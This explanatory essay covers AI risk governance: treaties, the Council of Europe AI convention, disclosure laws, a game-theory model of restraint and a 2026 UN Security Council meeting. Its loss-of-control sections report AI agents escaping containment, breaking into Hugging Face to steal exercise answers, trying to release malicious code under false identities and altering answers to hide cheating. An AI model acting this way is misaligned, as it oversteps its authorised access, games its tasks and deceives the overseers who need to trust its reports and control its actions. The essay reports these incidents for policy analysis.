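# International Treaties and Company Disclosures in the Governance of AI Risk

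## What treaties and company disclosures are, and who can make them

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and organisations made up of states, that binds them under international law. A disclosure is information that a developer (the company that trains an AI system) gives to the public, a government or an outside evaluator about itself or the system. Some developers disclose by choice and some because a law requires it. Governments use both tools to manage the risks of advanced AI. These risks include people using AI to make weapons or break into computer networks, and people losing control of the systems they build.

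Companies cannot conclude treaties. But because most governments cannot see what happens inside AI companies, officials who want an international agreement on AI have to get many of the facts from firms that will not be parties to it. Any agreement would affect those firms mainly through the laws of the countries where they operate.

### What counts as a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules on treaties. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law". Whether an agreement is a treaty depends on whether the governments meant to take on obligations under international law, not on its title. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* has entries for declarations, memoranda of understanding and exchanges of notes as well as for conventions and protocols. A summit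 statement in which thirty leaders promise to cooperate is not a treaty if they meant it only as policy. Under Article 6 of the Convention, every state has the capacity to conclude treaties.

Organisations of states can also conclude treaties. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) extends the definition of a treaty to agreements between states and international organisations, or among the organisations themselves. Each organisation's capacity to conclude treaties depends on its own rules. The term "international organization" covers only intergovernmental bodies, so a trade association or a charity does not qualify, however many countries it works in. The 1986 convention is still one state short of the 35 it needs to enter into force, but organisations already conclude treaties, and the European Union does so routinely.

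An agreement with a company is not a treaty under either Vienna convention, because a company is neither a state nor an organisation of states. In 1952 Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that Persia's 1933 oil concession to the Anglo-Persian Oil Company was also a kind of treaty. The judges held that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign corporation. In October 2026 the Council of Europe (2026), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, announced a framework cooperation agreement with Microsoft. Whatever that agreement obliges the two to do, it is not a treaty in this sense.

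### How a treaty reaches a company

The Council of Europe also produced the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which it describes as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. The convention is meant to keep the development and use of AI in line with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its progress so far illustrates how many steps are needed before a treaty affects what a company does.

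The organisation's members negotiated the text with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Canada. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, academia and industry also took part, though not as parties. The convention then opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

Signing a treaty usually binds a state to little. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that when a treaty requires ratification, signing shows only that a state is willing to continue the process. But under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to join.

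Ratification is a state's formal consent to a treaty. In many countries the government needs its parliament's approval first. For a treaty in the constitutional sense, a US president needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. The AI convention has slowed down at the ratification stage. According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty, the EU and 20 states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and Israel, had signed by 23 October 2026. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026.

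The EU's ratification alone does not bring the convention into force. Article 30 requires the consent of five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member state (Council of Europe, 2024). At least four more ratifications are therefore needed, three of them from member states, and the convention will enter into force a little over three months after the last of these. As of late October 2026, it was not in force for any party.

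If the treaty enters into force, each party must carry it out in good faith, and under Article 27 of the 1969 Vienna Convention it cannot use its domestic law to justify a failure to do so. But the treaty does not itself give a regulator in Oslo or London the power to fine a developer. For that, a state normally needs a national law with a rule addressed to the firm, and an authority to apply it. The AI convention leaves much of this to the parties, who may pass new laws or keep existing ones as long as they meet their obligations. They must also set up or name independent oversight bodies with the necessary powers, expertise and resources.

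The EU reversed the sequence by adopting its AI Act in June 2024, three months before it signed the convention. When it ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply it to private companies through the Act. A developer selling in Europe therefore has its duties under the Act, and would have them without the convention. The convention would add a promise to other states. The EU could still rewrite the Act, but it would have to keep meeting the convention's obligations and report on how it did so, first within two years and periodically after that. The promise is not especially strong, because a party can leave on about three months' notice and there is no compulsory court for disputes, which the parties are to settle by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

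### The choice over private companies

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For other private activity, Article 3 lets each party either apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies the convention, and may change that choice later.

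By October 2026, three parties or signatories had declared how they would address private actors. Norway and the EU will apply the principles and obligations to them, the EU through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. The remaining signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, had not yet made a declaration.

According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the convention, the duty to address private-sector risks is binding, but a party can meet it through "other measures" that are administrative or even voluntary, without passing new legislation. A state could therefore ratify the first AI treaty without putting any new legal duty on its developers. While the text was still a draft, a committee of the organisation's parliamentary assembly, PACE, regretted that it did not cover public and private actors equally, and wanted member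 states to accept the full obligations for companies when they ratified. The drafters allowed this latitude because the negotiating states had very different legal systems. They expected the parties that chose the looser option to develop their approach over time, though it is uncertain whether those parties will.

Three exclusions matter at least as much for advanced AI. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exclusion will often apply to an unreleased model on a company's own servers, although parties are still supposed to exchange information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research. China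 took no part in the negotiations, so it can join only by invitation after the convention enters into force, and only if the existing parties agree unanimously.

The convention's negotiators set out to write a human-rights treaty covering matters such as decisions on welfare, jobs and policing, not to govern dangerous capabilities, so these limits do not make it a failure on its own terms. But they do show that a treaty on AI does not automatically apply to the companies that build it.

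### Between a treaty and a press release

Governments and companies have several other ways to make promises or share information, and people often call all of them "agreements" or "transparency". These differ in whom they bind, who can enforce them and who can see which information.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can enforce it | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States and organisations of states that have consented | The other parties, by the means the treaty provides; a court only if the parties have accepted one | Usually the other parties or a joint body, sometimes the public |
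| Political commitment | No one in law | No court; voters, customers and fellow signatories can apply pressure | Whoever the promise names, if it names anyone |
| National disclosure law | Developers within reach of that country's law | A regulator or prosecutor, often with fines | The public for some documents, officials alone for others |
| Contract | The parties who signed it | Either party, in court or arbitration | The parties, within its confidentiality terms |
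| Voluntary report | No one | No one can compel the developer to publish another | Everyone, once the developer has decided what to leave out |

A political commitment is a public promise by governments or companies that no court can enforce. One example is the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Another is the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct from the same autumn, which directly addresses organisations developing advanced AI. Governments and companies can agree on such commitments quickly because breaking them has few consequences, but they can influence later treaties. The negotiators of the AI convention drew on the Bletchley Declaration and took the Hiroshima code into account.

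A government can pass a disclosure law, which places a duty directly on companies, without the consent of other states. The EU's AI Act is partly such a law, since it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to officials. The EU can set conditions for foreign companies that sell in its market, but it has little power over a company that trains a model elsewhere and never offers it in Europe. A report filed with one government also does not automatically go to another.

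Contracts deserve more attention than they get. A government buying AI services can require testing and reporting in the contract, and the AI convention applies its stricter public-sector rules to firms acting on a public authority's behalf. Contracts also govern much of the work of outside testers. For example, an embedded evaluator has continuing, employee-like access to a developer, under terms that set what the evaluator may publish and what the company may remove before publication.

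Voluntary reports are the most familiar kind of disclosure. Many developers release each major model with a long document, often called a system card, that describes the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. These documents can include much that no law requires, but the developer chooses the tests, writes the account, and can stop publishing them at any time. A false statement to customers or investors may break other laws, but an omission often will not.

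### What companies know and what governments know

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, a developer trains a model on enormous amounts of text, code and other data, using thousands of specialised chips, typically for weeks or months. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The model's abilities come from this training rather than from code written line by line, so the developer has to test it to find out what it can do.

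Such a test is called an evaluation. It may measure an ability, such as whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software. It may measure a tendency, such as whether the model misleads its supervisors when that would help it finish a task. It may also test a safeguard, for example by having testers try for days to get past the model's refusals. The results depend heavily on which version of the model is tested. An outsider who has only the public version runs into its refusals and may learn little about what the model could do without them, while the developer can test a version that never had them.

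This is one reason developers know things that governments do not. Another is that developers have access to a model before it is released. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. For those seven months, only the company, its partners and the testers it invited could examine the model. Developers also have records of the data and computing they used in training, and of which attempts failed. They know about incidents inside the company, such as a model taking an action during a test that nobody had authorised. They can see safeguards fail in use because they hold the logs of what users asked and what the model answered. A government might estimate from outside how much electricity a data centre uses or how many chips it contains, but neither figure shows what the chips are being used to train or what the finished model can do.

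Governments have some information that AI developers lack. Intelligence agencies may know what a rival country's laboratories are building, or who is trying to steal a developer's models, and they will rarely tell the developer all of it. Weapons knowledge is a harder case, because a tester judging whether a model's answer about a nuclear device is dangerous has to know which details are correct and which are hard to obtain, and much of that is classified. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went to the US National Nuclear Security Administration for help with this kind of testing. A company without such a partner may not be able to tell a harmless answer from a dangerous one.

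Governments also have unequal access to information about frontier AI. The United States and China can question frontier developers on their own territory. Most states have no such company to question, and would negotiate knowing only what developers had published and what better-informed governments chose to share. They have reason to want disclosures that cross borders, and some reason to distrust a treaty when all the facts behind it come from the governments they are negotiating with.

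People who work on AI risk disagree about how to use treaties and disclosures. Some want treaties soon, arguing that no country can protect itself alone from a dangerous system built abroad. Others think disclosure and national law can handle most of the risk, and faster. Some want disclosure first, to supply the facts for a later treaty, and others reject new international controls as unworkable or helpful to rivals. Treaties and disclosures do different jobs. A company's report can reveal a danger, but it doesn't oblige any foreign government to act. A treaty can create that obligation, though governments may still not know what is happening inside a company. The dispute is over whether each risk calls for information, binding obligations or both, in what order, and who decides.

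## Deciding which risks need an agreement between states

"AI risk" covers too much for one treaty. A chatbot that gives a customer bad financial advice and a model that helps someone grow a dangerous virus call for different responses, and no government has enough negotiators or goodwill to seek an agreement on everything. An official can sort the risks by asking four questions about each:

1. Does the harm cross borders?
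2. Is one state's restraint useless, or costly to that state, if others do not join?
3. Can a national regulator or the market act on the information alone?
4. Can other states check compliance?

When the harm stays in the country where a company sells its product, that country's law can usually deal with it. Harm that crosses borders concerns other states too, but they may still be able to protect themselves, for example by patching their own software. The case for an agreement becomes strong when states cannot protect themselves this way, and when a state that restricted its own developers would lose money or military advantage while the danger kept growing elsewhere.

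Officials can easily confuse two reasons why a regulator might do nothing about an alarming disclosure. If its parliament never gave it the power to act, the remedy is a national law. Officials have a reason to negotiate with other states only if the developer is abroad and out of the regulator's reach, because no national law can fully fix that.

Governments sometimes sign agreements they cannot check, so a treaty is still possible if the answer to the last question is "no". But such a treaty can achieve less, because a state that gives something up on trust may later find that the others did not do the same.

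### Four risks compared

The fear with biological weapons is that a model could guide someone with modest training through steps that once needed an expert. A contagious pathogen crosses borders easily. One country's restraint does little good, because an attacker needs only one capable model that will help, wherever its developer is. A health ministry that learned of such a model abroad could stockpile medicines and ask laboratories to screen orders for synthetic DNA, but it could not withdraw the model. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, which may make severe biological risks much harder to manage than cyber risks.

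The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids its parties to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, and requires them to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. In September 2026, Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council that all countries could agree to prohibit the use of AI to develop these weapons, according to *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua. For the convention's parties, that would largely repeat a ban they have accepted. A duty to test models for the ability to help develop biological weapons, and to keep safeguards on any that have it, would add more.

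The convention also has no inspectors. Negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft (Toda Peace Institute, *the limits of a coalition of democracies*). In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would work on an AI-assisted system for verifying the convention. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered this a meaningful change of rhetoric from a country that had long resisted many proposals to strengthen the convention, and noted that Russia quickly called the idea "brilliant". But The Trench's commentary on the speech, *a very thin gruel indeed*, found that the remarks lacked detail. Verification is difficult because a laboratory making vaccines uses much the same equipment as one making weapons. Testing a model's safeguards is easier, at least for models that inspectors know about and can access,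 so an agreement on safeguards may be easier to check than the ban it would support.

Cyberattacks also cross borders, and much faster than pathogens do. But information is more useful against cyberattacks, because a software maker that learns of a flaw can issue a fix, and users in every country can install it without an agreement between states. Safeguards on AI models can even hinder defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, suffered an AI-driven attack in July 2026. Its team tried to defend the platform with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team used an open Chinese model instead, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

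A ban on AI-aided cyberattacks would be very hard to verify, because many governments run secret cyber operations and attackers and defenders can use the same model to look for security flaws. Fast exchange of warnings is therefore a better first aim than a broad ban, though it may still need a modest agreement.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The attack on Hugging Face was a small case of loss of control. According to France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), OpenAI models got round the protections meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the platform between 9 and 13 July to steal the answers to an exercise. Versions of Anthropic's Claude, which should also have been offline, entered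 a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), Australia's prime minister disclosed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

Australia has little say over how an American developer trains its next model, so only the developer's own government can readily use a disclosure to intervene. If that government slows its developers while developers in another country continue, it remains exposed to risks from the foreign systems and may also lose its lead. Other states could partly check compliance with an agreement if they had access to the developers.

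It is uncertain how much harm to expect. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that the Hugging Face attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as poorly controlled, could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. That is one executive's forecast, but the incidents show that such systems can get out of a test and into someone else's computers.

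Consumer harm is the easiest risk for a country to handle alone. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice or a companion app manipulates a child, most of the harm occurs in the country where the company offers the service. That country can fine the company, order changes or ban the product, and its rules protect its own people even if neighbouring countries have none. Customers who learn about a fault can also switch to a competitor. A small country may struggle to enforce its rules against a provider that has no office or assets there, and may need help from the provider's home regulator, but regulators can often arrange that without a treaty.

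| Risk | Does harm cross borders? | Is restraint useless or costly alone? | Is information enough? | Can other states check? | Sensible aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes | Largely useless if a similar model is available elsewhere | No | Safeguards on known models, yes; secret laboratories, hardly | Agreement on testing and safeguards |
| Cyberattack | Yes | Costly, because defenders need capable models | Often, if it comes quickly | Hardly | Exchange of warnings |
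| Loss of control | Yes | Both | Mainly for the developer's own government | Partly, with access to developers | Agreement with checks |
| Consumer harm | Sometimes | No | Usually, with a national regulator | Seldom necessary | Disclosure rules and national law |

### Restraint as a game between two states

Game theory can explain more exactly why one state's restraint may depend on another's, and how information can affect this. Suppose that in each round, two states each choose whether to restrain their AI developers or let them race. The table lists state A's payoff first and state B's second.

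| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A single round is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Restraint can be worthwhile when states face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each state restrains its developers until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then races forever. The discount factor, d, is the value of a payoff one round from now relative to the same payoff today. It is close to 1 for a patient government and lower for one that cares mainly about the next few months.

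A state that keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets 4 in each of the k rounds before the other finds out and 1 in every later round, which is worth (4 − 3d^k)/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when 3 ≥ 4 − 3d^k, or

d^k ≥ 1/3.

The agreement can last only if governments value a payoff at the moment of discovery at least a third as much as the same payoff today. If cheating is discovered after one round, d has to be at least 0.33, so even quite impatient governments can keep the agreement. If discovery takes four rounds, d has to be at least 0.76, and if it takes twelve, 0.91. Anything that shortens the delay, such as a disclosure law, an inspection or a protected whistleblower, makes an agreement easier to keep, which is the main reason not to treat disclosure and treaties as rivals.

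However, two states may still race even if both are patient and each can quickly discover that the other is racing. If each expects the other to race forever, racing is still its best response, so they need a way to change course together, such as by negotiating.

Evidence of danger can change the payoffs. Suppose both governments become convinced that a state racing alone would probably lose control of what it built, so that its payoff falls from 4 to 2. If one state holds back, the other now does better by holding back too (3 rather than 2), and neither needs the threat of punishment to keep to restraint. But racing is still the best reply to racing. If p is the chance that the other state will hold back, restraint is worth 3p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should restrain its developers when p is at least one half. Officials then need to reassure the other state that theirs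 will hold back, which is easier than deterring the other from racing.

But both governments have to believe the evidence. If only one does, the other still expects a payoff of 4 from racing alone, so it will race. The convinced state will anticipate this and race too. Test results that a government shares only with its allies may therefore do little to change a rival's behaviour. A rival may also reasonably distrust warnings from the country with the most advanced models, since a slowdown might preserve that country's lead.

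These payoffs are illustrations, and real governments do not know their own. The two players are also equal, but the United States and China may not be. "We're leading now over China by a lot," Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). A state that thinks it is winning will value racing more. The game also leaves out companies and most states, which have no frontier developer to restrain but would still suffer from an accident.

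In the game, states also always discover hidden projects and never raise false alarms. In practice, a project might stay hidden, and a false alarm could destroy a sound agreement. Disclosures might also teach a rival how to build a better model. The most serious simplification may be that the game never ends. If one breakthrough gave a state a permanent advantage, or caused a disaster that nobody could reverse, discovering the project k rounds later would not help.

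### Amodei's change of position

Amodei's essays are useful to an official because they set out reasons for preferring disclosure and then for going further. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules he proposes, but an official can judge the arguments separately from that.

In 2025 he thought transparency should come first. As he explained in the June 2026 essay, Anthropic could see in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or behave dangerously on its own, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the worst risks. So the company supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use that evidence to write narrower rules.

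By June 2026 he believed the evidence now existed. His main example was Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, from which he concluded that frontier models threatened the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. He no longer thought transparency was enough, and wanted regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Approved outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed.

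For the rest of the world, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies. Its members would coordinate these safety rules, share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, and gradually admit other countries that met their standards. The Toda Peace Institute objected that states are more likely to regard rules as legitimate if they helped shape them. It noted that governments designed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections for rivals as well as friends, but acknowledged that verification has always been harder in biology and computing. The objection is strong because friendly states need the least reassurance about each other. The best defence of the coalition is that controlling chips might slow an outsider without the outsider's consent, though it also gives the outsider a strong reason to build its own chips.

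In September 2026 Amodei went further and called for companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. Two things had convinced him: AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Now he thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He set out three steps:

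1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing access, so that outsiders can verify its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise stand in their way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

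He added that the steps need not come strictly in that order. Putting evaluators first still makes sense in the game, because it helps people notice a broken promise sooner.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, turned to legislation and proposed five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a controlled pace for frontier development as a whole. Amodei still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wanted the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. These two aims are in tension. Roytburg reported in September that looser chip controls were among the main things President Xi wanted from Washington, so a negotiator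 who rules them out gives up one of the best concessions the United States could offer.

### A treaty now, or disclosure rules

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, wants a treaty now. Its researchers argue that nobody knows how to control an AI system far more capable than people, and that building one with present methods would probably kill everyone, whoever built it. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft agreement, to be led by the United States and China, that would stop the most dangerous development, partly by limiting training compute. If MIRI is right about the danger, a state that races alone brings catastrophe on itself and everyone else, instead of receiving a payoff of 4 or 2. No informed government would then want to win the race, and the remaining problem would be to convince governments of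 the danger and verify that everybody had stopped. People who doubt MIRI's premise think the treaty would give up enormous benefits to prevent something that may never happen.

Other campaigners want practical action without committing to one text. Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) gives the Future of Life Institute's response to world leaders' speeches at the UN that September. The institute campaigns against a race to superintelligence. Aguirre welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions to match the urgency.

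Ilan Strauss and Tim O'Reilly, who founded the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council, compare AI with corporate finance, where standard accounts let investors, lenders and auditors judge companies they cannot see inside. They have argued that AI developers should likewise disclose, in a standard form, the measurements they already use to manage their systems. Regulators would learn what good practice looks like and could improve the rules over time. Disclosure works well for consumer harm and for any risk that an insurer can price or a customer can avoid. It works much less well for biological weapons, because most victims of an epidemic would not be customers of the company whose model helped to cause it.

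### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September 2026 and used it to call a meeting on AI and international security, which Barrot chaired. The Center on International Cooperation described it as the Council's first meeting to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. At a Council open debate a year earlier, summarised in the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*, speakers had weighed the benefits of AI against its use as a weapon.

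The UN Security Council offers an alternative to a treaty. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all UN members must carry out the Council's decisions. In 2004 the Council used this power in Resolution 1540, which requires every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. A similar resolution on AI could bind all UN members without ratification, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France could veto it. The September meeting was a briefing and created no obligations.

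Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, opened with the summer's incidents. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. Bengio said the companies admit that their products pose catastrophic risks but offer no convincing technical solution. According to Xinhua, he asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.

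Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, fast incident reports, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about new threats. He said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that people can keep them safe. He argued for government involvement on democratic as well as technical grounds, and ABC News quoted him as saying that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone." He also denied that a race left OpenAI no choice, and said that the company had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. If that is true, companies have more freedom than the two-state game implies. But ABC News noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the week after their leaders began calling for a slower pace.

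Amodei proposed to the Council narrow agreements that every country could support, ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, and common testing standards with a notification system for serious incidents. Delangue was more worried that a few companies and countries would have powerful AI while everyone else went without. He thought this was the greatest danger, so he asked for mandatory sharing of the full records of what AI agents do, and for more open-source AI.

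The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that the executives were saying the world could not leave prevention to them, and that "they are right", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He promised to make control of AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, aiming for a single set of global standards. Such standards could fall well short of a treaty. Barrot wanted rules made within the UN, and compared the moment with the beginning of the atomic age.

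The United States opposed a global mechanism to control "super AI". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development", and that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". He said each country should instead make its own arrangements for understanding and using the technology, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he would not stifle the growth of AI, which he described as bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it.

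The United States had already taken this position in June 2026, when Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, urged governments to see AI as an opportunity rather than something to restrict, and to work through partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). It was still open to some cooperation, and in the week of the Council meeting it proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. The United States objects to new global institutions with authority over AI development, which is compatible with bilateral deals and domestic regulation.

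China's ambassador, Fu Cong, favoured global governance but worried about who would run it. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), the fullest account of his speech, reports that he insisted every country may choose its own AI technology, condemned exclusive blocs that force others to take sides, and asked for the UN to be the main channel. He wanted a widely accepted global framework soon, with a greater say for developing countries. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he repeated much of this at another Council debate on 24 November and also warned governments against stretching the idea of national security too far. Fu's speeches do not support Trump's public claim in September that China, like the United States, wanted to leave AI exactly where it was.

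Roytburg reports that Pakistan's foreign minister wanted people to keep judgement and control over AI, but warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg read this as a reference to American chip controls. Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026 with 29 countries. The two-state game doesn't account for Pakistan's concern, because it assumes that restraint is worth the same to both sides. A country without advanced chips may think a freeze on development would leave it permanently at the bottom. Negotiators who want such countries to join will probably have to offer them access to AI as well as protection from it.

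Russia's position on this point was closer to the American one. Its deputy ambassador said that states should decide on controls at national level, and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus, according to the Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). Russia and the United States, two of the five states with a veto, would therefore probably resist a binding resolution.

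Many others want more. Canada and 19 other countries jointly called for stronger oversight the day before the meeting (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year an inclusive framework for managing AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

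### How well each case stands up

Disclosure changes little when nobody who receives the information has the power to act. The French government, for example, knew enough about the July attack on a French-American company to describe it in detail, but the main step Barrot reports taking was to call a meeting. Barrot also thought it naive to suppose that governments had heard about every incident.

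A supporter of disclosure can fairly reply that this is an argument for giving regulators more power, and that information has to come first. Amodei's history supports the reply, because evidence about a model moved him from transparency to binding rules. But national powers stop at the border. If the United States can block an unsafe American model, other countries benefit, but they depend on the US government's judgement and have no say when it decides to let the model through. The American case for national rules has the same gap. It works for consumer harm and for any danger from a country's own developers, but national rules don't protect Americans from a careless developer in a country with weak rules.

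The main argument against an early treaty is that it may lock in the wrong rule. Amodei says Anthropic has had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. When it writes a rigid list of requirements for future models, some that hardly matter can end up taking 95% of the effort, while some of the largest risks turn out to be missing from the list. A law is harder to change than a company policy, and a treaty is harder still, because under Article 40 of the 1969 Vienna Convention an amendment normally binds only the parties that accept it.

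The strength of this objection depends on the risk and the rule. States have agreed for half a century that nobody should make biological weapons, so a duty to test whether models can help make them is unlikely to look mistaken in five years. A numerical limit meant to prevent loss of control might look mistaken by then, because researchers disagree about what makes a system uncontrollable. The objection also relies on governments being able to learn from their mistakes. If a first failure could be irreversible, a rule that is too strict may be better than no rule, though it would delay medicines and reduce growth.

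Waiting for certainty is also risky, because negotiations are slow. The Council of Europe's AI convention was still not in force two years after it opened for signature. If states start negotiating only once a danger is well understood, they may get the right rule several years late. For loss of control, they could reasonably begin with duties that will remain useful however the science turns out, such as reporting incidents, testing models and admitting outside evaluators, and leave limits on development for a later agreement. Anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger will find this far too little, since a state could fulfill all these duties and still race to develop more powerful AI.

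## Getting the information from AI companies

Before a government proposes a duty to test models for biological risks, for example, it has to convince its own ministers and then foreign ones that it has the facts right. Companies hold most of those facts and never disclose many of them.

### Five questions and who can answer them

A negotiator needs to know whether the risk is real, how soon it will come, what anyone can measure, what a limit would cost, and whether other states could check compliance. The answers are in different records held by different people.

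| Question | Records that help answer it | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Is the risk real? | Test results, including those for versions without safeguards; logs of incidents, near misses and attempted misuse | Developers, outside evaluators, weapons and intelligence agencies |
| How soon will it come? | Plans for training runs; results from successive internal models; chip orders | Developers, chip makers, cloud companies |
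| What can be measured? | Test methods, repeated results, cases where two testers disagreed | Developers, evaluators, government AI institutes |
| What would a limit cost? | Revenue by product, research budgets, customers' dependence on new models | Developers, investors, customers |
| Could compliance be checked? | Computing logs, chip inventories, electricity use, data-centre locations | Developers, data-centre operators, power companies |

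Developers appear in every row, and their interests differ from row to row. A developer has reason to exaggerate what a limit would cost. It may play down a danger to protect sales, or play it up to get rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. An official should therefore get at least one answer to each question from someone other than a developer.

Investor documents can help, because a company that hides a known risk from shareholders may face lawsuits. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But a negotiator can't tell from such a broad warning which model, test or year it refers to.

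Employees are another source. Basu also mentions a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people inside the company foresaw problems, but no official channel relayed their warnings outside it. *California SB 53* (2025), the first of three American state laws on frontier models, forbids developers to punish safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. It doesn't protect staff who warn a foreign government. It also doesn't cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

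Some information from AI companies should go only to certain recipients. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed an early scheme for deciding who receives what. Governments would receive all the information, including plans for training runs, data and model design. Other developers and independent experts would receive only the information on risks, safeguards and incidents, including near misses, and a developer would receive its competitors' safety reports only if it filed its own. Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that the categories of information overlap, since a method for making a model behave well is both a safeguard that others should copy and part of what makes the model valuable.

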